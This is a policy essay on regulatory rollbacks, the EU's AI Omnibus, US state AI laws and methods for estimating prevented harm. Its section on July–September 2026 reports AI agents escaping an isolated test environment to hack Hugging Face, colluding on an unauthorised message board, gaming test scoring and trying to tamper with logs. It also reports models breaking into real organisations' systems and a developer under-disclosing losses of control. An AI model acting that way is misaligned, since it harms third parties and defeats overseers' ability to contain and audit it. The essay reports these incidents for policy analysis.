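In July 2026, the FAA proposed to override state and local laws on meal and rest breaks for airline crews. The proposal's official title begins "Ensuring Passenger Safety", but *FAA Proposes Federal Standard for Crew Breaks* (Ryan, 2026) reports that lawsuits prompted it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also called for faster aircraft certification, citing long approval times and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). Delay is a drawback, especially if the new aircraft are safer than the old ones, but the length of the process doesn't show which checks are unnecessary.

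The FAA made two more important changes in 2025. In July it allowed larger light aircraft under simplified rules, partly because smaller ones had a good safety record under them. That record is relevant, but heavier and faster aircraft may have different accidents. In September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final approvals for finished 737 MAX and 787 planes. The FAA had taken over these approvals after the crashes and later production problems. Boeing and the FAA were to issue them in alternate weeks so that officials could compare the faults each found.

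### Rollbacks that nobody remembers

Few people outside banking would remember the 2018 law if Silicon Valley Bank had not failed. A high proportion of well-known rollbacks will therefore have ended badly, even if most rollbacks did no harm.

Some of the disasters will also be coincidences. Suppose a government repeals 200 safety rules that have no effect, each in a field with a 2% chance of a disaster every year. Within five years, a disaster will have followed about 19 of the repeals. If the FAA had repealed an air traffic rule in 2024, many people would have blamed the repeal for the mid-air collision over Washington in January 2025, whether or not the rule had anything to do with it.

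A fairer method is to list every repeal in a given period before looking at the outcomes, then compare the affected fields with similar ones where the rules stayed the same. Even then, the harmless repeals might not be typical, because a sensible government removes the least useful rules first. For example, safely deleting 50 obsolete references to pilot certificates provides almost no evidence about whether repealing a limit on pilots' hours would be safe.

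People also overlook some harmful rollbacks, because when the harm appears decades later, hardly anyone connects it with the repeal.

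## How the EU's AI obligations fared in the 2025–2026 simplification

Lawmakers changed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems before most companies had to comply, as with the chemical safety duties that EPA rescinded in 2019. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. The proposal needed a quick decision because the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026.

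National governments agreed their position in the Council on March 13, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. Two parliamentary committees agreed theirs five days later. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the full Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

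### What happened to each obligation

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays some obligations, weakens others and adds two bans:

| Outcome | Obligation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use | From August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027 |
| Delayed | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028 |
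| Softened | AI literacy | Firms must support staff learning, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level |
| Softened | Registration of systems that developers consider exempt | Developers still register, but publish less |
| Moved | AI in machinery | Requirements will come from the EU's machinery law |
| Kept | Fundamental rights impact assessments | Can refer to existing data protection assessments |
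| Added | Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Apply from December 2, 2026 |

The delay will last much longer than 16 months for some systems. If a developer sells at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company that launches a program for ranking job applicants in October 2027 could still be selling the same program in 2032 without having met the duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

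*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and its allies, warns that this gives developers a reason to launch early. They could have done so before the original deadline, but they now have 16 more months. Many AI products change often, so some of these exemptions may not last long.

The Commission had proposed a flexible start date. The duties would have started six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards or other help was available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. That makes planning easier, but also means the duties can't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

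The AI literacy duty, by contrast, had applied since February 2, 2025. It required companies to make sure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Under the new wording, companies must "take measures to support" that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level. An employer could probably comply by offering a short course, even if its staff learned little.

Most of the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery makers. Instead, the Commission has to write similar requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028, the same date as for AI in other products. The omnibus requires a consistent level of protection, but nobody can check whether the new requirements provide it until the Commission has written them.

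EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety and may miss other problems, such as software that monitors workers or sets their pace of work. It attributes the change to pressure from industry and the German government. EDRi opposed the change, so it is not a neutral source, but Niestadt also reports that several business organisations wrote to lawmakers in March 2026 asking for AI requirements in sectoral laws. Manufacturers knew which rules they wanted to avoid, while few factory workers are likely to have followed the negotiations.

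Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. AI that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near is still a safety component, but AI that only plans the arm's route to save electricity may not be.

Lawmakers kept fundamental rights impact assessments but postponed them along with the other high-risk duties. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some companies have to consider whom the system could affect, how it could harm them and how the organisation would respond to any harm. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the assessments, but worries that organisations will simply point to their data protection paperwork, which may not cover harms unrelated to personal data.

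### The case for more time

The Commission's main argument was that neither companies nor governments were ready. In 2023 it had asked Europe's standards organisations to write technical standards for the high-risk requirements. These standards are voluntary, but a company that follows them is presumed to comply with those requirements and can sometimes check its own product instead of paying an outside body to do it. According to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the proposal, the organisations missed their deadline of August 31, 2025. Many national governments had also missed an August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the law.

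These were real problems. A small company without standards to follow might have hired expensive lawyers and still guessed wrong about how to comply. In one consultation, 77.5% of the responding companies developing AI called the timetable their main difficulty with the Act.

The Commission shares some responsibility for the late standards. It updated its request for them to match the final text of the AI Act only in June 2025, ten months after the Act entered into force and two months before the standards were due. Consumer groups and some standards bodies argued that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent the money early, while competitors that had done nothing gained time.

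Europe's data protection authorities took a middle position. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EDPB, which represents national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, accepted that some reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective". But they worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly. They also wanted the literacy duty on companies kept in full.

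The Commission called its amendments technical and prepared no full impact assessment, just as it had skipped one for the urgent proposals that the European Ombudsman criticised. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that the Commission could at least have compared the delay with leaving the law unchanged, and considered the risks people would face during it. Officials could also have examined a partial delay. A hospital doesn't need a technical standard to write down which patients an AI system might treat unfairly, so some duties might have started on time. Those duties would still have required guidance and someone to enforce them, and a staggered start might have confused companies, but an impact assessment is supposed to compare options like these.

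### How the Commission calculated the savings

The European Commission estimated that its AI amendments would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year. Almost all of this comes from two changes, literacy and the high-risk delay. It calculated the savings for these and for registration as follows:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' literacy duty | 1.65 million firms × 13.5% that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
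| Delay the high-risk duties | 34% × (€100–500 million for compliance + €100 million for verification) | €68–204 million |
| End registration of self-exempted systems | 222,750 firms that use AI × ⅓ that develop it × 10% in high-risk areas × 20% exempt × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |

The literacy estimate depends mostly on the assumed average cost of €1,000 per firm. The Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the AI Act early, and 44 responded. The percentages it reports imply that 36 answered the question about literacy costs. Thirteen of them put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and ten chose a higher range. The Commission thought the average for all firms would be much lower, because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train their staff anyway. It chose "up to" €1,000 without showing how it reached that figure. If the true average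 is €300, the saving falls to about €67 million.

It also assumed that companies would no longer have any literacy duty. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker one, so the actual saving is probably smaller. The Jacques Delors Centre adds that governments can hardly offer useful training without spending money themselves, a cost the Commission did not subtract.

For the delay, the Commission began with its 2021 estimate of what the high-risk duties would cost if standards were available. It then used the same survey to estimate how much more companies would pay without them. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% by 50–80%, and 26.67% by 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. Those percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered.

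The Commission doesn't explain how it turned these answers into an average of 34%. One way to get that figure is to use the middle of each range, count the highest group as exactly 80%, and treat everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase:

*(0.20 × 80%) + (0.1333 × 65%) + (0.2667 × 35%) ≈ 34%*

Leaving out the companies that gave no figure would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. In this respect the Commission may have underestimated the cost of applying the rules on time.

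But it also listed the saving as recurring every year, although the extra cost would disappear once companies had standards, with or without a delay. Under the American ten-for-one accounting, which spreads a temporary saving over all future years, a one-year saving of €68–204 million would count as only about €5–14 million a year.

Ending registration would save little under any method of calculation. The total is €148,500, or €100 for each of 1,485 companies. In the same document, the Commission put the cost of one national official at €60,000 a year, so the saving would pay for about two and a half officials. If authorities in 27 countries needed three more officials in total to find systems that the register would have listed, ending registration would cost more than it saved.

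### Lost protection without a number

In Section 3.4 of the staff document, the European Commission considers how the amendments would affect society, safety, fundamental rights and the environment, but doesn't estimate how much protection people might lose. It accepts that the delay could postpone the benefits for fundamental rights. It calls this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be impossible or extremely expensive, which would restrict companies' freedom to do business.

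The Commission expected its proposal to have no effect on safety, because the proposal changed neither which systems the law covers nor what it requires of them. This argument is weak because, if a requirement prevents injuries, delaying it by a year allows injuries it would have prevented. The Commission recognised this reasoning for fundamental rights, and it applies to safety too.

The loss may still be small, because medical devices, lifts and toys remain covered by their own safety laws, and requirements that companies couldn't interpret might not have prevented much harm. The Commission could have presented evidence for this. Its explanation also doesn't fit the final law, because Parliament and the Council later moved machinery and narrowed the definition of a safety component.

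The Jacques Delors Centre calls the whole exercise a cost-savings analysis rather than the cost-benefit analysis the Commission said it had done. Nobody had good data on the harm the duties would prevent, so the Commission could not have estimated it precisely, but it could have done a break-even analysis. Suppose a wrong decision by a high-risk system, such as an unfair loan refusal, costs the person affected €2,000 on average. A delay that saves €204 million a year would do more harm than good if it allowed more than 102,000 such decisions a year, or about one for every 4,400 people in the EU. At the lower estimate of €68 million, the threshold would be 34,000. Experts could then have discussed whether numbers like these were plausible.

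### Why registration survived

A developer can decide that its own system is an exception even in an area that the AI Act treats as high-risk. For example, a program that only sorts job applications into folders by language may qualify because its task is too narrow to pose a significant risk, but a program that ranks the applicants would not. Because developers make this judgement themselves, the Act requires them to register exempted systems in a public EU database.

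The Commission wanted to end this registration because it considered the burden unjustified for systems without significant risk. Telecoms companies supported the idea. But the developer's claim may be the only evidence that a system is low-risk, and one purpose of the register is to check such claims.

Under the Commission's proposal, developers would still have had to write down their reasoning, and authorities could have asked to see it. EDRi points out that authorities might not have known whom to ask. The data protection authorities warned that developers would become too optimistic about their own systems and that the savings would be marginal, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards*. Consumer groups and doctors also objected, as did an official committee that includes employers and trade unions, even though it supported most of the omnibus.

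The Council restored a simplified version of registration in March, and the parliamentary committees did the same. In the final law, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They could not cite any accident or injustice that the register had prevented, because developers did not yet have to use it.

Developers no longer have to publish a summary of why they consider a system exempt or a list of the countries where they sell it, although they still have to name the legal exception they rely on. A researcher will be able to see that a company claims its hiring software performs a narrow task, but not the company's reasons for claiming this. An authority can still request the full reasoning. The change saves each company well under €100, but it removes some of the information that would have made the register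 most useful to outsiders.

### Bans after visible harm

The two new bans cover realistic sexual images, videos or audio of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell systems designed to produce such material, or systems that could foreseeably produce it unless they have taken reasonable precautions. Users violate the bans only if they set out to create the material.

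The Commission's November proposal contained neither ban. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs to make women, and in some cases children, appear undressed, and posted the results publicly. The Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026. The Council added the bans to its position in March, and the parliamentary committees also supported a ban on intimate images made without consent. The European Parliament and Council refer in the law to the spread of "nudification" apps without naming any incident, but the timing makes the Grok scandal the most likely trigger for the bans.

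An earlier warning came in September 2023, when more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, and they adopted it the next year without banning such apps. A separate EU law in 2024 required member states to make sharing such pictures a crime.

EDRi agrees that the harm is severe but objects to lawmakers' response. The AI Act already provides for a yearly review of its list of banned practices, which would have allowed more consultation. EDRi fears that companies will block lawful material to be safe, including sexual health information. The Commission's staff document could not have assessed this risk, because the bans were not in the proposal. Lawmakers were therefore willing both to postpone obligations and to add new ones without a full assessment.

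### Unseen harm or unready standards

The omnibus provides some support for the conclusion that lawmakers banned a visible harm and postponed protection against unseen ones, but less than the contrast between the ban and the postponement suggests.

The high-risk duties had no record of success or failure because they had never applied. The stated reason for delaying them was that standards and authorities weren't ready, and nobody in the Commission argued that a lack of incidents showed the duties were unnecessary. The same lack of readiness could have delayed a rule against a very visible harm. The bans need far less preparation. A company doesn't need to read a technical standard to understand that it must not sell an app that digitally undresses people, but it may need one to know how accurate an exam-marking program has to be.

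The bans also had few open opponents, because hardly any company wants to defend software that makes child abuse images. But thousands of respectable companies would have to pay to comply with the high-risk duties. Lawmakers might therefore have found the bans easier to pass even if the harms had been equally visible.

Some of the harms that the high-risk duties address had been visible for years. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and had used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Although the scandal was well known, lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits, along with the other high-risk duties.

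Registration and the rights assessments both survived, although no one could point to a victim either had saved. This is also hard to reconcile with the theory that lawmakers protect people only from harm they can see. A clear explanation of what authorities would lose without registration, and the very small saving from removing it, seem to have been enough to keep it.

The literacy duty fits the theory better than the high-risk delay does. The duty had applied for nine months when the European Commission proposed to end it. The Commission wrote that the duty did not achieve its objective, but the evidence it presented was mainly about cost and confusion. About half of the companies that answered a survey question said that uncertainty over the duty had caused them extra expense. The Commission presented no comparison of how well staff understood AI, or how often they caught its mistakes,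 before and after the duty took effect. The duty may have been useless, since companies didn't know what it required. But if a trained employee had stopped an AI system from rejecting a qualified applicant, the Commission's calculation would not have included that benefit.

The savings estimates were similarly unbalanced across the proposal, with officials calculating the cost of registration down to half an hour of work but putting no figure on lost protection. The figures can't show whether this imbalance changed the outcome. Most lawmakers may have supported the delay only because they didn't think the rules could work by August.

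The next deadline, in December 2027, will be a better test of why lawmakers postpone the duties. If the standards and authorities are ready well before then and lawmakers still postpone, they will need a reason other than lack of readiness. If the standards are late again, pressure for another delay will be strong whether or not anyone has been harmed. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, might see that as further proof that the duties themselves need to change.

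### The Digital Fitness Check

On the day it proposed the omnibus, the Commission also launched the Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The Commission wants to know how the laws together affect competitiveness, where they overlap, and what it should change in the second half of its term, which ends in 2029. A public consultation closed on March 11, 2026. That month, the Jacques Delors Centre reported that the Commission planned to adopt the results in the first quarter of 2027.

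It makes sense to study the combined burden. A company that makes an AI medical device may have to satisfy laws on medical devices, data protection, cybersecurity and AI, and each law could look reasonable to an official who examines it alone. But several laws can also protect people better together than separately, and that added protection is harder to measure than the burden. EDRi fears that companies will use the review to reopen rules they dislike, as it believes they did with the omnibus.

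On that timetable, the review will finish at least eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. Companies will be able to report what they have spent preparing, but nobody will be able to measure what the duties prevent. The Commission plans a separate evaluation of the AI Act in 2029. By then the duties will have applied to hiring software and similar systems for about two years at most, and to AI in products for less than 18 months. The delay has also postponed some information the evaluation could use, including developers' reports of serious incidents.

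The Commission could use the extra time to collect evidence before the duties start. For example, it could pay researchers to send matched job applications to employers that use AI, and record how often the software rejects equally qualified people from different groups. If researchers repeated the test in 2029, officials could compare the results instead of relying on another survey of what companies spent.

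## How US AI obligations fared before and after visible incidents

In Europe, bans on fake intimate images followed a scandal, while duties to prevent less visible harms were delayed by more than a year. The United States allows a comparison over time. For two years, American lawmakers argued about the dangers of advanced AI with few accidents to point to. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that act with little human direction, had broken into another company's systems during a test. If visible incidents protect precautionary rules, such rules should have done badly before that announcement and better afterwards.

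### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models before release and keep the ability to shut them down. It would also have required "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm such as mass casualties, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

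Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He agreed with the bill's supporters that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that any regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He pointed to bills he had signed against "specific known risks" such as deepfakes. He also objected that SB 1047 was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

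These positions may be compatible, even though nobody can have a record of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Newsom may have meant evidence that researchers can gather without waiting for an attack, such as how quickly AI systems are getting better at hacking. The experts he asked for advice that month later accepted simulations and deliberate tests as evidence.

Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", according to The Hill, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This objection didn't depend on the lack of incidents, and it was fair, because the cost of training a model is only a rough guide to its danger. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI researchers had helped to draft it and that developers acknowledged the risks. Many people in the technology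 industry had also opposed the bill, so the demand for evidence may not have decided its fate.

### Repeal in Washington, delay in Colorado

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised the repeal during the campaign, and its stated reason was that the order hindered innovation, not that there had been no accidents. But the repeal removed a duty that could have helped officials learn of a danger before it hurt anyone.

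In September 2025, the White House science office asked businesses and the public which federal rules unnecessarily hindered AI. As in other reviews, respondents could more easily describe a rule's paperwork than an injury it had prevented.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law's aim as protecting consumers from algorithmic discrimination, such as hiring software rejecting qualified applicants of one race more often than others. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it. They first postponed its start date from February to June 2026. On May 14, 2026, they replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), so the original never took effect.

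The new law, which starts on January 1, 2027, is narrower (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It focuses on telling people what happened to them. A company that uses software to help decide on jobs, housing, loans or health care must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and say how to ask for a human review (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*).

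The 2024 law would also have required companies to assess their systems for discrimination. That matters because a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation but can't see whether the software turns down equally qualified women more often than men. The new law helps more with harm a person can notice than with a pattern that appears only in statistics. Its supporters can answer that a duty that companies understand protects people better than a vague one that legislators keep postponing.

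### Laws that passed without a disaster

A year after his veto, Newsom signed a different AI safety law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. No AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) credits the report by Newsom's experts as the basis for the law.

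SB 53 was easier to defend because it required less. Developers could release a model without the state's approval, and many already published their own safety plans. Anthropic, a leading developer, endorsed the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the law and that legislators gave up provisions on safety and liability. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

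Illinois then went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual independent audits of large developers (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The legislature passed it in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). States can evidently adopt and even strengthen precautionary obligations without a visible incident.

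### The federal attempt to override state laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. But on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband money.

The order argued that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, particularly start-ups, and that American firms needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win the global race in AI. It also claimed that Colorado's law might force AI models to give false answers in order to treat groups equally. The first concern is reasonable, since a small company with customers in every state may need legal advice on each state's rules. A single federal standard could solve that problem without reducing protection, but the order did not create one.

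Trump asked advisers to draft a federal law and told them to leave state rules on child safety alone. By then, several families had blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. The exemption fits the idea that rules are more likely to survive when the harms they address have visible victims, although politicians rarely want to oppose child protection anyway.

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little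 about the dangers of advanced AI. The dispute continued after the summer's incidents. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

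METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored. In the same report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents worked together for days on ways to cheat and tried to tamper with logs.

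Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. It judged the behaviour misaligned, or contrary to its developers' intentions, because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests in August.

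The incidents did little damage but changed the debate a great deal. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". According to The Decoder, METR also wanted independent investigators to examine what in a model's training had caused such behaviour, work that could take weeks or months.

Many of these incidents became known only because someone looked for them, so the quiet period before July was partly due to a failure to look. TechSpot reports that Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and that its first three incidents involved only six of them. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. Newsom's September order says that some agents had been hacking other companies undetected for months. California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it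 lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

### What governments did next

Newsom reacted quickly, asking state agencies on September 18 for recommendations on independent checks of developers' safety plans, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. He had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order did not itself require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

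The recommendations came out in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory state standards, outside testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also gain the power to cap AI that designs its own successors, but the report does not recommend using that power immediately. This frustrates the campaign behind AI Special Session's *Newsom*, which fears that the evidence will come too late.

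By early December, the incidents had changed fewer legal duties than the announcements suggest:

| Obligation | Status | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits in Illinois | Law | Signed before OpenAI's disclosure |
| Certified safety assessors and a register of AI auditors in California | Law, with preparations due in 2027 | Legislators introduced both bills in 2025; Newsom signed them in September 2026 and set deadlines |
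| Compulsory outside checks, wider incident reports and shutdown powers in California | Recommended | Newsom's order cites the incidents |
| Power to cap self-improving AI in California | Recommended | The announcement cites the incidents |

The incidents may have helped the two California bills become law, but can't have inspired them. On December 1, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom planned another order to let agencies prepare for them, but his term was ending. His successor, Xavier Becerra, had promised independent verification and "real shutdown authority" and would probably have to decide whether to call a special session.

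California also used existing laws when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair business practices and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If he is right, officials could have required better safeguards before it happened.

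The federal government investigated too. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission used its existing powers, so the inquiry added work for the companies but no new safety rule.

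Trump's language changed more than federal law did. In September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. None of this appears to have produced a binding federal safety duty for AI developers by early December.

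### How much the incidents explain

The incidents influenced Newsom, whose September order cites agents that defeated security controls and hacked other companies. He had asked for empirical evidence in 2024, and the incidents gave him some by 2026. But the order also cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, as well as company leaders' calls for slower development and stricter rules. An Anthropic researcher had also caused alarm by resigning with a warning that AI could kill everyone. It is impossible to say how much Newsom would have done without these other pressures.

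The federal government received the same news and did much less. Trump cited competition with other countries as a reason to avoid regulation both before and after the incidents. This suggests that an incident can strengthen the case for a rule without overcoming a government's reasons for opposing it. The federal response might still change, because Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. But *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main campaign issue, so the result is poor evidence that voters were responding to the break-ins.

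Lobbying also continued after the incidents. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that in October, businesses from technology, banking and other industries pressed Colorado's attorney general to revise his proposed rules, partly because they thought the time to comply was too short. Enforcement was already on hold after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law in April (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). California's rules on automated decisions were still due to start on January 1, 2027, so such rules could survive without a dramatic incident. But the break-ins did little to help Colorado's officials defend theirs, since an attack on Hugging Face doesn't show whether hiring software treats people fairly.

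## Estimating the harm that did not happen

When officials have no recent accident to help them defend a rule, they can try to estimate the harm that would have occurred without it. Analysts have five main ways to estimate this counterfactual harm or to work around the lack of direct observations, and each has a characteristic weakness.

### Comparing places: the year 2000 problem

The simplest method is to compare the harm in places or firms that had the rule with the harm in otherwise similar ones that lacked it, and to treat the difference as the rule's effect. The result can be hard to interpret, as the year 2000 computer problem shows.

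Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs run from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists late Medicare payments, some double billing by credit card companies and an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange, but no serious disruption.

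In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin compares countries that prepared for the Y2K bug with those that did not. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe had much trouble, and neither did America's small businesses, many of which were not ready. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted and that, except for a few critical systems, organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke.

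The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replies that developing countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping with failures. The Senate committee adds that latecomers did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using tools and lessons from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies also repaired their own systems abroad, so American repairs may have helped to protect Italy.

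Quiggin answers that Italy had plenty of computers, and that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. He adds that if borrowing other people's solutions was enough, Australia could have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. This is a good argument against Australia's spending but a weaker one against American repairs, because somebody had to develop the solutions first.

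Such spillovers are the main weakness of comparisons. Suppose two similar countries would each have had 100 failures. One repairs its software and has 10, while the other uses the repaired software and has 15. Comparing the two countries would suggest that the repairs prevented five failures, although they prevented 90 in the first country and 85 in the second.

Poor records made the comparison even harder. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries.

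Better evidence was available before 1 January 2000. Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, when many financial systems were already handling dates in 2000. Quiggin points out that nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, and argues that the best estimate for 2000 was therefore zero. That goes too far, because by the rule of three, a year without failures is compatible with an expected number as high as three, which on Gartner's timing would mean up to about six in 2000. Even six failures would have been far from the collapse some people feared.

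Experts had also predicted that 2–3% of the chips inside equipment such as lifts and medical devices would fail. Tests in late 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, so testing a sample earlier might have saved a lot of money. The Senate committee still judged the whole effort justified, but it was partly defending its own work. Quiggin was likewise defending the sceptical articles he had published before 2000. Australia's official report on the programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

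### Modelling a world without the rule

If a rule applies everywhere, scientists have no country without it to use for comparison. But if they understand how the harm comes about, they can model it, check the model against past measurements, and then run the model with and without the rule to estimate how much harm the rule prevented.

The best-known example concerns the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a model of the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and temperatures that had reproduced past observations well. To simulate a world without regulation, they assumed that production of the chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974, compared with 12–17% a year for CFCs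 before then.

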